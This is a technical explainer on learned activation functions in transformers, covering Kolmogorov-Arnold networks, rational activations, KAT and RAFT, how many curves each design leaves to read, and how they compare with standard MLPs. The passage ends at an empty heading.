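# Whether single learned activation functions stay readable in large transformers

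## What is a learned activation function, and what does it mean to read one?

An activation function is a rule that turns one number into another, and a neural network applies it to the values passing between its layers. In most networks, the designer picks the rule and training doesn't change it. A learned activation function gets its shape from training, like the rest of the network. It still has one input and one output, so anyone can plot it, and sometimes the plot is a recognizable curve, such as a sine or a parabola. This has attracted researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because nearly everything else a network learns is stored in large tables of numbers that are hard to understand by looking at them.

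Learned activations have a long history, but *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) brought them new attention with the Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), a design built entirely out of learned curves. On small scientific problems, the researchers could sometimes read a formula directly from the trained network. Language models use a different architecture, the transformer, and learned curves would have to replace one particular part of it.

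### The feed-forward block

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for each one. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 124 million parameters (trained numbers), uses vectors of 768 numbers and passes them through twelve layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token's vector take in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The feed-forward block (FFN) then processes every token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it, usually after a rescaling step, and adds its result on top:

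$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x}).$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so by the middle of the network a single coordinate holds the sum of many earlier contributions.

The FFN is normally a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two layers of weights:

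$$\mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x}) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + \mathbf{b}_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the incoming vector into a longer list of weighted sums (3,072 in the small GPT-2). The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each sum separately, and $W_2$ combines the results into a vector of the original length. Without $\sigma$, the block would be a single linear map, since $W_2(W_1\mathbf{x}) = (W_2W_1)\mathbf{x}$. A common activation function is ReLU, which returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape.

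A hidden unit of this block computes $\sigma(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j)$. The weighted sum measures how far the vector points in some direction, and the activation determines how much of that measurement gets through. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) points out, for the same formula, that training adjusts the weights and biases but leaves the shape of the nonlinearity fixed. Plotting that shape, which is the same for all 36,864 hidden units in the small GPT-2, therefore reveals nothing about what a unit has learned.

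Liu and colleagues had this part of the transformer in mind from the start. They say that MLPs hold almost all of a transformer's parameters outside the embeddings (the table of starting vectors for tokens) and are typically harder to interpret than attention without extra tools. The first claim is a bit strong, since MLPs of the usual width hold about two thirds of those parameters. That is still the larger share, so a readable replacement would be worth having.

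### Moving the learning into the curve

A KAN layer drops the weight matrix. Every connection from an input $i$ to an output $j$ carries its own learned function of one number, called an edge function, and the output node only adds up what arrives:

$$\text{output}_j = \sum_i \phi_{ji}(x_i).$$

A layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs thus has $n_{\text{in}} \times n_{\text{out}}$ curves, and a deeper KAN stacks such layers. A list of node counts gives the network's shape, so a [2, 5, 1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, with ten edge functions leading into the hidden nodes and five leading out. The name comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold about building functions of many variables from addition and functions of one variable. Researchers dispute the theorem's relevance to machine learning.

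To make a curve trainable, one has to describe it with a finite set of numbers. Liu and colleagues use B-splines, smooth curves that join polynomial pieces end to end. They divide a stretch of the horizontal axis into $G$ intervals, where $G$ is the grid size, and build the curve as a weighted sum of small bumps $B_i$. They then add a fixed smooth function, SiLU, which makes training easier:

$$\phi(x) = w_b\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x) + w_s\sum_i c_i B_i(x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

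With pieces of polynomial order $k$, there are $G + k$ bumps. Cubic pieces on five intervals therefore need eight coefficients $c_i$, which together with two scale factors make ten trained numbers on a connection where an MLP has one weight. Each cubic bump covers at most four neighbouring intervals, so changing one coefficient bends the curve only locally. The grid initially covers the range from −1 to 1, but the method adjusts it during training to match the incoming values, stretching it if they run from −3 to 3, for example. A reader who plots an edge function should keep to the range that the data reach, because training has not fitted the curve outside it.

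A rational activation describes the curve in another way, as one polynomial divided by another:

$$R(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \frac{a_0 + a_1x + \dots + a_mx^m}{1 + b_1x + \dots + b_nx^n}.$$

With a numerator of degree five and a denominator of degree four, this also takes ten numbers. It needs no grid, and every coefficient affects the whole curve. If the denominator reaches zero, the value goes to infinity, so practical versions alter $Q$ to prevent that. A designer can replace GELU with $R$ and keep both weight matrices, or let a group of channels share one $R$. A rational activation always has an explicit formula, but ten fitted coefficients explain little, and a person still has to look at the plot to see whether it resembles anything familiar.

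| Unit | What it computes | What training sets | What runs along the curve's horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MLP unit | $\sigma(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j)$ | weights and bias | a weighted sum of all inputs |
| MLP unit with a rational activation | $R(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j)$ | weights, bias, and the coefficients of $P$ and $Q$ | the same kind of weighted sum |
| KAN node | $\sum_i \phi_{ji}(x_i)$ | a whole curve for every connection | a single input, for each curve |

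The last column matters most for reading. An edge function takes one upstream value as input, so if that value has a meaning, the curve's horizontal axis has the same meaning. A learned curve on an MLP unit takes a weighted sum as input, so the reader has to interpret the weights to understand what the axis represents.

KANs and MLPs differ less mathematically than they seem to. In the conference version of *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) accept as reasonable the criticism that one can rewrite a KAN as an MLP and vice versa. The two still differ in how much of the computation a person can see in a plot.

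### Recovering a formula from data

The clearest case of successful reading is a toy problem from the KAN paper. The target is

$$f(x, y) = \exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2),$$

and Liu and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who has data points from this function but does not know the formula. She starts with a [2, 5, 1] KAN, which is larger than necessary. It has fifteen edge functions, or roughly a hundred trained numbers on a coarse grid.

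Ordinary training would fit the data and spread the work over all five hidden nodes. To prevent this, the method adds a penalty for using many functions. It measures the size of an edge function by its average absolute output over the training data, written $|\phi|_1$, and adds these up over a layer to get $|\Phi|_1$. It also computes the entropy of the layer,

$$S(\Phi) = -\sum_{i,j} \frac{|\phi_{ij}|_1}{|\Phi|_1}\log\frac{|\phi_{ij}|_1}{|\Phi|_1},$$

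which is large when many functions contribute equally and small when a few dominate. Ten equal functions give log 10, about 2.3; two equal functions and eight silent ones give log 2, about 0.7. Training then minimises

$$\ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\Big(\mu_1\sum_l|\Phi_l|_1 + \mu_2\sum_l S(\Phi_l)\Big),$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are usually 1, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the penalty presses. The size term alone does not do the job: without the entropy term the network keeps many duplicate curves.

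After this training, four of the five hidden nodes look useless. A pruning step removes them automatically. It scores each node by its largest incoming and largest outgoing edge functions, and keeps the node only if both scores exceed a threshold, 0.01 by default. This leaves a [2, 1, 1] KAN with three edge functions, one from $x$, one from $y$, and one from the hidden node to the output.

Alice now looks at three plots and guesses: a sine, a parabola, an exponential. If she has no idea, the software can propose candidates from a library. She replaces each spline with the function she has named. A learned curve will rarely be an exact textbook sine, since it may be shifted or stretched, so the software fits four constants in $c\,f(ax + b) + d$ to line up the named function $f$ with the spline. Training then continues on those constants alone. The error drops to machine precision, the limit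 of what the computer's arithmetic can resolve, and the program prints the result:

$$1.0\,e^{1.0y^2 + 1.0\sin(3.14x)}.$$

That final drop in error makes the reading convincing, because a wrong guess for any of the three curves would normally leave some error that no choice of constants could remove. But Liu and colleagues chose a target that three edge functions can represent exactly, and their example assumes a user who guesses correctly, so it shows how well reading can work under favourable conditions.

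### Shape, input and role

Alice learns three things about each curve, which are worth distinguishing because someone reading a larger network may learn one without the others.

A learned activation function has a readable shape if a reader can describe its curve in a short formula or phrase. The curves here have readable shapes because they are $\sin(\pi x)$, $y^2$ and an exponential.

She also has a readable input, meaning that she knows what quantity the horizontal axis represents. In the first layer, the axes are $x$ and $y$, which she supplied herself. The exponential's axis is the value of the hidden node, which is unlabeled. Alice knows that it stands for $\sin(\pi x) + y^2$ only because she has already read both curves that feed into it. The node still has no natural zero or unit. For example, the network could double both incoming curves, stretch the exponential horizontally by a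 factor of two, and give exactly the same answers.

Finally, Alice knows each curve's readable role, which is what it contributes to the output. The third curve, an exponential, turns the sum of the first two into the final answer, so each of those two multiplies the output by a factor. Moving $y$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the output by $e$, about 2.7, whatever the value of $x$. For any fixed $y$, moving $x$ from 0 to −0.5 cuts the output to about 37% of its previous value. With those facts she could predict the effect of altering or deleting any one of the curves.

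Even in a very small KAN, a person can recognize the shape of each learned function without knowing what it is for. When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to multiply two numbers, pruning left a [2, 2, 1] network with six edge functions, all linear or quadratic. None of these functions multiplies the two numbers on its own. The network uses the identity $2xy = (x+y)^2 - (x^2+y^2)$, and a person sees what the functions are for only after spotting that identity across all six.

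Another of their tasks was the relativistic formula for adding velocities, $(u+v)/(1+uv)$. Liu and colleagues built a five-layer KAN for it by hand, but pruning produced one with only two layers. In hindsight, the two-layer version matches a physics trick of converting velocities to "rapidities", which can be added directly. A reader who doesn't know about rapidities would see two odd curves and probably not recognize the trick. They comment that compact solutions like this may make interpretation subtle, because the network compresses the information into a smaller space than people are comfortable with.

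The knot theory experiment goes further because it used real research data. The task was to predict a property of a mathematical knot, its signature, from 17 other known properties. A [17, 1, 14] KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6% test accuracy. Because the plotting tool fades out weak curves, the researchers could see at once that three of the inputs mattered most. The inputs and their rough roles were easy to read, but the formulas were not. Converting a [3, 2, 1] KAN into symbols gave an expression with 84.0% accuracy, made of nested sines, tangents and exponentials with some two dozen fitted constants. The formula that human mathematicians had found earlier fits on one short line and scores 83.1%. Although each curve in the KAN had received a name from the library, the whole expression was still close to unreadable. The researchers got something similar to the human formula only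 after they imposed a ratio of polynomials.

Names can also be ambiguous. In a physics problem about where electrons in a disordered material stop moving freely, researchers tried two readings of the curves for one variable in a pruned KAN with eleven edge functions. Calling them hyperbolic cosines gave about 97% accuracy, and calling them parabolas gave 95.4%. The true law contains a hyperbolic cosine, but someone who didn't know that could reasonably have settled for the parabola, especially as the two curves look alike near zero.

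### Why it works on small networks

The procedure is easier in the toy example because Alice has only three curves, her axes are named, and there is only one hidden quantity between input and output. With more layers, understanding each axis depends on having read everything before it correctly. If there are more curves, someone has to look at them all and then work out what they do when added together.

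Other researchers who use KANs also tie readability to size. *seqKAN* (2025), which adapts KANs to sequences, attributes their interpretability to splines, each of which combines several parameters into one graph that a person can recognise as a familiar function. It adds that KANs are a viable alternative to ordinary networks only where they need considerably fewer and narrower layers. *LabelKAN* (2026), which applies KANs to bird communities, attributes their interpretability partly to their small size. For comparison, Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, count 884,736 edge functions in the feed-forward blocks of a language model with only 10 million parameters.

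Small size is no guarantee, though. Liu and colleagues varied the settings on the toy problem, where the ideal outcome is three active curves, and found several ways to miss it:

- With no sparsity penalty, all five hidden nodes stayed active and some of their curves were near copies. At $\lambda = 0.001$ two nodes survived, almost identical apart from a minus sign. Only at $\lambda = 0.1$ did a single node remain.
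- An unlucky random seed (the number that fixes the network's starting values) could leave the pruned network larger than it needed to be.
- When the grid was too coarse, individual curves lacked the flexibility to do the job and the network combined several of them, which made the result harder to interpret.
- Extra layers could turn into near-identity curves that pass their input straight through, which is harmless. But with SiLU as the added fixed function, the default choice, they could also produce a complicated structure despite the penalty.

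Too few layers can also make the learned functions harder to read. For a function of four variables that nests squares inside sines inside an exponential, a three-layer [4, 2, 1, 1] KAN with 11 edge functions learned smooth curves. A two-layer [4, 9, 1] KAN with 45 edge functions fitted the data less well, and some of its functions oscillated wildly. The authors knew the right depth because they had written the formula, but nobody knows the right depth for predicting text, and transformer designers choose the number of layers for other reasons.

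So whether a learned curve is readable depends partly on the problem and partly on using a penalty, a pruning step and some trial and error. If someone trains a transformer with learned activations without these measures, unreadable curves would not be very surprising and would not prove that readable ones are impossible.

### What the designers claimed

Liu and colleagues recommended KANs to people who care about interpretability or accuracy and can accept slow training, "at least for small-scale AI + Science problems." Their KANs usually trained about ten times slower than MLPs with the same number of parameters, which they regarded as an engineering problem. They suggested "kansformers", transformers with KANs in place of the MLPs, as future work but ran no experiments on them. They also left open whether language modelling has suitable representations by smooth one-variable functions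 and, if so, whether training would find them.

The conference version says the work's major limitation is the small scale of its examples. The follow-up project, KAN 2.0, also focused on science. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and fundamental physics to which several of the authors belong, describes it as a way to rediscover conserved quantities and symmetries from data, and lists chemistry and biology as the next fields to try.

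The most direct statement about language models is in a personal note from the designer of KANs on the code repository's introductory page, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs)*. The designer, who has repeatedly been asked whether KANs will be the next generation of large language models, answers, "I don't have good intuition about this." The designer warns that one probably can't plug KANs into a machine learning system without tuning, and adds that interpretability can mean "wildly different things" for language models and for science, which makes it hard to apply the paper's conclusions to language models.

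The note does not spell out the difference, but the toy example suggests one. Alice was looking for a formula that existed, and she knew she had found it when the error fell to machine precision. Nobody has a formula for the next word in a text, so anyone reading a curve in a language model needs another way to check the reading.

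## How are learned functions put into a transformer, and how many are left to read?

Researchers have put learned functions into transformers in several ways, and the designs differ widely in how many curves they contain. Some give every connection in the FFN its own curve, or tens of millions of curves in a model the size of the small GPT-2. Others use one curve for a whole layer. To compare the designs fairly, we can fix the dimensions at twelve layers, vectors of 768 numbers, and 3,072 hidden units in each FFN. These are the dimensions of the small GPT-2 and of the standard mid-sized models for reading text (BERT) and classifying images (ViT-B).

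### A curve on every connection

The most direct way to replace the MLP is with a KAN. An MLP of this size has two weight matrices, one from 768 to 3,072 dimensions and one from 3,072 back to 768, with 4,718,592 weights in total. A KAN with the same layout replaces each weight with a learned edge function, so it has 4,718,592 functions in each layer and 56,623,104 in the whole model.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer*, give the parameter count of a KAN layer as

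$$d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}} \times (G + K + 3) + d_{\text{out}},$$

where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs, $G$ is again the grid size and $K$ the polynomial order. An MLP layer needs only $d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}} + d_{\text{out}}$. (Qiu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *PowerMLP*, count $G + K + 2$ numbers per curve, which matches the coefficients and two scale factors described earlier. The difference of one hardly matters here.) Even on a coarse grid of three intervals with cubic pieces, Yang and Wang's formula gives nine numbers per curve. The FFNs would then hold about 510 million parameters, where the ordinary ones hold 57 million.

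The arithmetic grows faster still. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single addition, multiplication or similar operation on two numbers. A weight costs two FLOPs each time the network uses it, one to multiply and one to add. A B-spline edge function costs

$$9K(G + 1.5K) + 2G - 2.5K + 3$$

Cubic pieces on three intervals take 204 FLOPs. The layer also computes SiLU once for each input, which adds little.

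Most of the cost comes from how the standard method builds the bumps $B_i$. It starts with box functions, each equal to 1 on a single grid interval and 0 elsewhere, and then blends neighbouring pairs into wider and smoother bumps:

$$B_{i,k} = r_{i,k}\,B_{i,k-1} + (1 - r_{i+1,k})\,B_{i+1,k-1}, \qquad r_{i,k} = \frac{x - t_i}{t_{i+k} - t_i}.$$

Here the $t_i$ are the grid points, $k$ is the order reached so far, and the blending share $r_{i,k}$ grows from 0 to 1 as $x$ moves from $t_i$ to $t_{i+k}$. Cubic bumps take three rounds of blending, which must run one after another. Qiu and colleagues say KANs are slow because of this recursion.

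Yang and Wang name three obstacles to using such layers in a large transformer, one of which is the recursion. Graphics processors (GPUs), on which nearly all large models train, are fast when they do the same simple operation on many numbers at once, and matrix multiplication is the ideal case. They have no optimised built-in routine for B-splines, and because each coefficient affects only a short stretch of its curve, the work is scattered in a way that GPUs handle badly.

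Another obstacle is that every connection needs its own coefficients, as in the formulas above, so memory use and arithmetic multiply as the layers get wider.

The remaining obstacle is initialisation, the choice of a network's values before training. If each layer typically makes its numbers larger or smaller than the ones it received, the effect compounds with depth and training becomes unstable. Designers therefore choose starting weights that keep the variance of the signal about the same from layer to layer. Yang and Wang calculate that the default settings of KANs turn an input variance of $\sigma^2$ into roughly $0.01 + 1.064\sigma^2$, assuming the simplest splines, which are flat steps. The 0.01 is the contribution of one spline, and a node in a layer of width 768 adds up 768 of them with independent starting coefficients. On the same assumptions, they would together contribute a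 variance of about 7.7, several times that of a normalised input.

### How people made it fit

The KAN transformers that researchers have trained contain fewer than the 56.6 million curves above. The best-known attempt with images is Vision-KAN, which replaces the MLPs of a vision transformer (ViT), a transformer that cuts a picture into patches and treats them as tokens. Yang and Wang list its largest version, ViT-B + KAN, at 199.8 million parameters, whereas 56.6 million cubic splines would need 450 million or more.

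The explanation is a narrower hidden layer. According to the project's notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Vision-KAN* (2024), the tiny model has a width of 192 and a hidden width of 192, where an ordinary vision transformer would use a hidden width of 768. The same layout at width 768 gives $2 \times 768 \times 768 \times 12$, or about 14.2 million curves. The published parameter totals fit this count, since subtracting the roughly 30 million parameters outside the FFNs leaves 170 million, or twelve per curve, and the tiny and small versions also have twelve per curve. So the largest version had about a quarter of the curves that a like-for-like replacement would need, and Yang and Wang report that it failed to train.

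Alves and Vicente went further in their language model of about 10 million parameters and removed the hidden layer. Each of its six FFNs is a single KAN layer from 384 inputs to 384 outputs, with 147,456 edge functions. The grid is very coarse, with only two intervals, so each curve takes six numbers, one for each of five bumps and one for the SiLU term. The FFNs therefore have about 5.3 million parameters, fewer than the 7.1 million weights of ordinary MLPs with the usual fourfold hidden width. The model has 884,736 curves in total, coincidentally the same number as the tiny Vision-KAN.

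Without a hidden layer, every output of the block is a sum of functions of single coordinates:

$$\text{output}_j = \phi_{j,1}(x_1) + \phi_{j,2}(x_2) + \dots + \phi_{j,384}(x_{384}).$$

A block like this can apply any curve to each coordinate, but it can't make the effect of one coordinate depend on the value of another, so it can't, for example, multiply two coordinates. The small KAN that learned multiplication needed a second layer of curves, and an ordinary MLP can approximate a product because its activation function acts on mixtures of coordinates. In this language model, any such interaction has to come from attention, from the rescaling step before the block, or from several blocks in sequence. However, the design is about as easy to read as an FFN can be, because every curve takes a coordinate of the (rescaled) residual stream as its input, with no hidden nodes to decipher in between.

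The function on each connection can also be something other than a spline. Alves and Vicente replaced each spline with a tiny MLP that has one input and one output, so a reader can still plot it. They tested this variant, called MLPEdge, at the scale of the small GPT-2 as well. In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described KANs as not convincingly demonstrated at the scale of large language models.

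### Sharing curves within a layer

Yang and Wang aimed to remove all three obstacles. In vision transformers of 5.7, 22.1 and 86.6 million parameters, they left attention unchanged and replaced each two-layer MLP with two new group-rational KAN (GR-KAN) layers. The resulting model is the Kolmogorov-Arnold Transformer (KAT).

Instead of splines they use a rational function called the Safe Padé Activation Unit, which Molina, Schramowski and Kersting had introduced some years earlier:

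$$F(x) = \frac{a_0 + a_1x + \dots + a_5x^5}{1 + |b_1x + \dots + b_4x^4|}.$$

The absolute value keeps the denominator at 1 or above, so it never reaches zero. Evaluating $F$ requires no recursion and takes 21 FLOPs when the polynomials are nested as $a_0 + x(a_1 + x(a_2 + \dots))$.

The absolute value in the formula can put a corner in the curve wherever the expression inside it changes sign, which normally includes $x = 0$, so a corner there may come from the formula rather than the data. Far from zero, the curve normally approaches a straight line with the same slope on both sides, because the numerator has degree five and the denominator degree four. GELU and SiLU are flat on the left and rise on the right, so $F$ can imitate them only over a limited range. Yang and Wang fit it between −3 and 3.

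Cheaper curves would not have been enough with one on every connection, so they also made connections share. They divide the incoming channels (the coordinates of the vector) into eight groups and give each group one function. At width 768 that means 96 channels per function. Each connection keeps a single number of its own, the weight $w_{ji}$:

$$\text{output}_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,F_{g(i)}(x_i),$$

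where $g(i)$ is the group that channel $i$ belongs to.

The function in this sum depends on the input channel $i$ and not on the output $j$. The layer can therefore compute $F_{g(i)}(x_i)$ once for each channel and reuse the result for every output. After that, all that remains is to multiply by the weights and add, which is an ordinary matrix multiplication:

$$\text{GR-KAN}(\mathbf{x}) = W\,\mathbf{F}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{linear}(\text{group\_rational}(\mathbf{x})).$$

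A GR-KAN layer is a learned activation function followed by an ordinary linear layer. Yang and Wang call it "a specialized MLP". It differs from a standard MLP in that its activation function is learned, comes before the weights, and varies from group to group.

The curves add little computation. A GR-KAN layer takes $(2m + 2n + 3)\,d_{\text{in}} + 2\,d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$ FLOPs, with $m = 5$ and $n = 4$. With 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the curves take about 16,000 FLOPs and the matrix takes 4.7 million. Still, *FlashKAT* (Raffel and Chen, 2025) reports that KAT trained more than a hundred times slower than a ViT of the same size, because of how its code used the GPU's memory.

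Even the eight functions in a layer are not fully separate. Yang and Wang found that the model did better when all groups shared the coefficients of the numerator and each had its own denominator. The preprint of the paper, *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer* (Yang and Wang, 2024), has it the other way round, with a shared denominator. Both versions count $m + n \times g$ extra parameters for $g$ groups, which fits the later wording. (Strictly there is one more, since a numerator of degree five has six coefficients, and Raffel and Chen include it. But their own speed tests give every group a numerator as well as a denominator, so implementations may vary.)

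If the numerator is shared, all eight curves in a layer must cross zero at the same points and have the same sign everywhere else, because the denominators are always positive. The groups can differ only in how much the denominator shrinks the shared numerator at each value of $x$.

### Starting from an ordinary transformer

The two GR-KAN layers in each block of KAT together compute

$$W_2\,\mathbf{F}_2\big(W_1\,\mathbf{F}_1(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_1\big) + \mathbf{b}_2.$$

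Yang and Wang first choose the coefficients of the curves. They fit $\mathbf{F}_1$ to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and $\mathbf{F}_2$ to Swish, another name for SiLU. Then they choose the starting weights to suit the curves. For a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ independent inputs, the output variance equals the input variance if

$$\mathrm{Var}[w] = \frac{\alpha}{d_{\text{in}}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\mathbb{E}[F(x)^2]}.$$

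They estimate $\alpha$ numerically, assuming $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, which is reasonable just after the rescaling step. $\alpha$ is 1 for the identity and about 2.8 for Swish, because Swish suppresses most negative inputs and the weights after it must compensate.

When $\mathbf{F}_1$ is the identity, the expression above reduces to $W_2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + \mathbf{b}_2$. KAT therefore begins training as an ordinary transformer, apart from small errors in the fitted curves. Any unusual shape in the curves afterwards comes from training.

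The same correspondence lets KAT start from a trained ViT. Yang and Wang copy both weight matrices of the ViT into the GR-KAN layers, set $\mathbf{F}_1$ to the identity and $\mathbf{F}_2$ to an approximation of the ViT's activation function, and continue training from there. This avoids repeating the early training, and the KAT starts with whatever the ViT had learned, stored in the same weight matrices.

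Some designs fall in between. *ViKANformer* (2025) builds sine, Fourier, radial-basis or polynomial expansions into the feed-forward layers of a vision transformer, dimension by dimension. Giving each input channel its own curve, followed by a weight matrix, would make $768 + 3{,}072 = 3{,}840$ curves per layer at the dimensions used here. Alves and Vicente also tested a grouped version with degree-three polynomials, again with eight groups, and rational GR-KAN models of up to 286 million parameters. Their "KAT-style" model uses B-splines and also puts KANs into the attention layers, so despite its name it isn't a small version of Yang and Wang's KAT.

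### One curve per layer

The design with the fewest functions is older than KANs. In *Transformers with Learnable Activation Functions*, Fang, Lee and colleagues (2022) took the architecture of BERT, a text model that fills in missing words, and replaced only the activation function in each FFN. They called the result RAFT (rational-activation-function transformer). Its activation function $F$ is the same safe rational unit that KAT uses, with degrees five and four. They tried degrees of four and five for both polynomials and chose the pair that matched GELU closely between −3 and 3 at low complexity. Each of the twelve layers has its own $F$, shared by all 3,072 hidden units in that layer.

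Fang and colleagues count nine coefficients per function, or 108 in a model of roughly 110 million parameters. The printed formula needs at least ten per function, six for the numerator and four for the denominator, so the true total is probably 120 or a little more. The coefficients' learning rate was about seven times the peak rate for the rest of the network, and it stayed constant while the other rate declined.

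RAFT initializes its learned functions as GELU. Training diverged when they were initialized as the identity instead, which leaves the whole FFN linear. KAT initializes half of its functions as the identity without trouble, but each block has a second function that supplies the nonlinearity.

### Counting what is left

The table gives the number of functions each design has with twelve layers of width 768. Hidden layers are 3,072 wide unless the table gives another width. The counts are calculated for equal dimensions, and most of the KAN rows do not describe models that anyone has trained successfully.

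| Design of the FFN | Learned functions | Where each function acts |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer KAN, same layout as the MLP | 56,623,104 | one connection |
| Two-layer KAN with hidden width 768, as in ViT-B + KAN | 14,155,776 | one connection |
| Single-layer KAN, as in Alves and Vicente's small model | 7,077,888 | one connection |
| One function per input channel | 46,080 | every connection leaving one channel |
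| KAT | 192 | every connection leaving 96 or 384 channels |
| RAFT | 12 | 3,072 hidden units |
| Standard MLP | none (one fixed function) | all 36,864 hidden units |

KAT has 192 learned functions, one for each of the eight groups in each GR-KAN layer, with two such layers in each of its twelve blocks. With shared numerators, each layer has 38 coefficients, for a total of 912.

At ten seconds per curve, a person could look through all of RAFT's curves in two minutes and KAT's in about half an hour. The 884,736 curves in Alves and Vicente's 10-million-parameter model would take more than a working year, and those in the full-sized KAN nearly eighty working years. These times don't include working out how the curves fit together. For the models in the table with this many curves, a computer has to sort and summarise them while a person looks at a sample.

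### What the weight matrices took over

KAT and RAFT look much more manageable to read, but their curves show much less of what the network has learned. In a KAN, one coordinate can affect one output through a bump and another through a rising line, and a plot of the two edge functions would show the difference. In a GR-KAN layer, that coordinate passes through the same function for every output. Its connections differ only in a weight, which can scale the curve vertically or flip it upside down but can't otherwise change its shape. The other channels in the group share that function.

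So the matrix $W$, not the curves, explains why two outputs of a GR-KAN layer respond differently to the same input, just as in any MLP. KAT-B has 86.6 million parameters, including 56.6 million weights in these matrices and about 900 numbers that shape its curves. RAFT has even fewer curves, and two hidden units in the same layer can differ only in their weights and biases.

Separate curves can be trained in a transformer, at least in a small one. Yang and Wang tested their three changes one at a time on the tiny model, which has 5.7 million parameters. With rational functions and the new initialisation but no sharing between channels, it reached 74.8% accuracy at recognising images, against 74.6% with sharing, but took 38 hours to train instead of 12. Sharing therefore made training faster, while most of the improvement in accuracy over the earlier KAN came from the initialisation. They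 ran this test only at the smallest size, so it doesn't show whether a model fifteen times larger could also train with separate curves. They also found that going from 8 groups to 16 or 32 made almost no difference to accuracy, so a designer who cares about accuracy and speed has little reason to add more curves, even if someone reading the model would want them.

Having more curves doesn't guarantee that they are informative either. Qiu and colleagues prove that KANs can reproduce a family of networks that includes ordinary ReLU networks, over any bounded range of inputs. Their construction uses two layers of edge functions for each layer of the original network. For a ReLU network, the functions in the first layer are all straight lines whose slopes are the original weights, and those in the second are either copies of ReLU or zero. A person could name every curve correctly and would still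 have to work out what the KAN does from the slopes.

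## At equal size and compute, do these transformers match standard ones?

Few developers would train large models with readable curves if the curves made those models much slower or less accurate. So far, the results differ between images and text. In image transformers of up to 87 million parameters, rational activations roughly match standard ones or do slightly better, but training takes longer. In language models, designs with a few shared curves roughly match ordinary FFNs at 14 million parameters but did worse in short tests at 286 million. Designs with a separate curve on every connection did worse at both 14 and 125 million.

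### What to hold equal

Researchers can compare two models at equal parameter counts, equal FLOPs or equal running time, and which model does better may depend on that choice. The parameter count determines how much memory a model takes up, the FLOP count measures how much arithmetic it does, and the running time determines how long someone has to pay for the hardware.

The first weight matrix in an FFN of the small GPT-2 has 2,359,296 weights and uses 4.7 million FLOPs per token. A KAN layer with cubic curves on three intervals needs nine parameters and 204 FLOPs for each curve. If it has as many parameters as the matrix, it can have 262,144 curves, but it uses 53 million FLOPs, eleven times as many as the matrix. Limiting it to the matrix's FLOPs leaves only about 23,000 curves. A KAN could easily win at equal parameters but lose at equal FLOPs, because the FLOP limit makes it a much smaller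 network.

FLOP counts also depend on whether connections share spline bumps. The figure of 204 is for a layer where every connection builds its own. If all the curves leaving a channel use the same grid, the layer can build the bumps once and reuse them for every output, so each connection only has to multiply by its coefficients and add. Alves and Vicente count this way and get about 1.8 million FLOPs for a KAN layer in their 10-million-parameter language model, less than the 2.4 million for the MLP it replaces. The formula behind the 204 figure gives about 26 million for the same layer.

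Running time also depends on the hardware and the code. Better code can speed up a model without changing its parameters or what it computes, so a slow result may be due more to the code than to the design.

### Small networks that are not transformers

*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs with MLPs at equal parameter counts and again at equal FLOPs. It used 28 datasets: eight of images, eight of general machine learning problems, two of audio, two of text, and eight formulas from the original KAN paper. The networks were small, mostly with one or two hidden layers, and the KANs' hidden layers had at most 16 nodes. For each dataset, the researchers trained many versions with different widths, grid sizes and polynomial orders, and plotted the best result at each size.

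MLPs did better than KANs on all the image datasets, both audio datasets and six of the eight machine learning problems. They also did better on one of the two text datasets, a set of news articles. On the other, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical, KANs seemed to do better at equal parameters and MLPs at equal FLOPs.

KANs clearly beat MLPs only on the formulas, winning seven of eight at equal parameter counts. At equal FLOPs, the two were about level on the formulas, with KANs ahead on two and behind on one. Yu and colleagues count FLOPs as if every connection computed its own bumps, which puts KANs at a disadvantage. But that choice doesn't affect the equal-parameter results, and MLPs won most of those too.

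The researchers then gave MLPs B-spline activation functions to find out where the KANs' advantage came from. These MLPs matched or beat the KANs on the formulas, which suggests that the advantage there came from the splines and not from having one on every connection. Splines brought little improvement on the images. In a further test on four datasets, networks with a spline on every connection did not perform significantly better or worse than networks with splines on only the inputs or outputs.

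KANs also forgot more than MLPs when Yu and colleagues trained both on handwritten digits in three batches, first 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. Afterwards, KANs with 400,000 parameters got 0% on the first two batches, while MLPs of the same size got 74% and 65%. KANs' curves can change locally, which might help protect old knowledge while the network learns something new, and the original KAN paper had reported this effect for functions of one variable.

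### KAT on images

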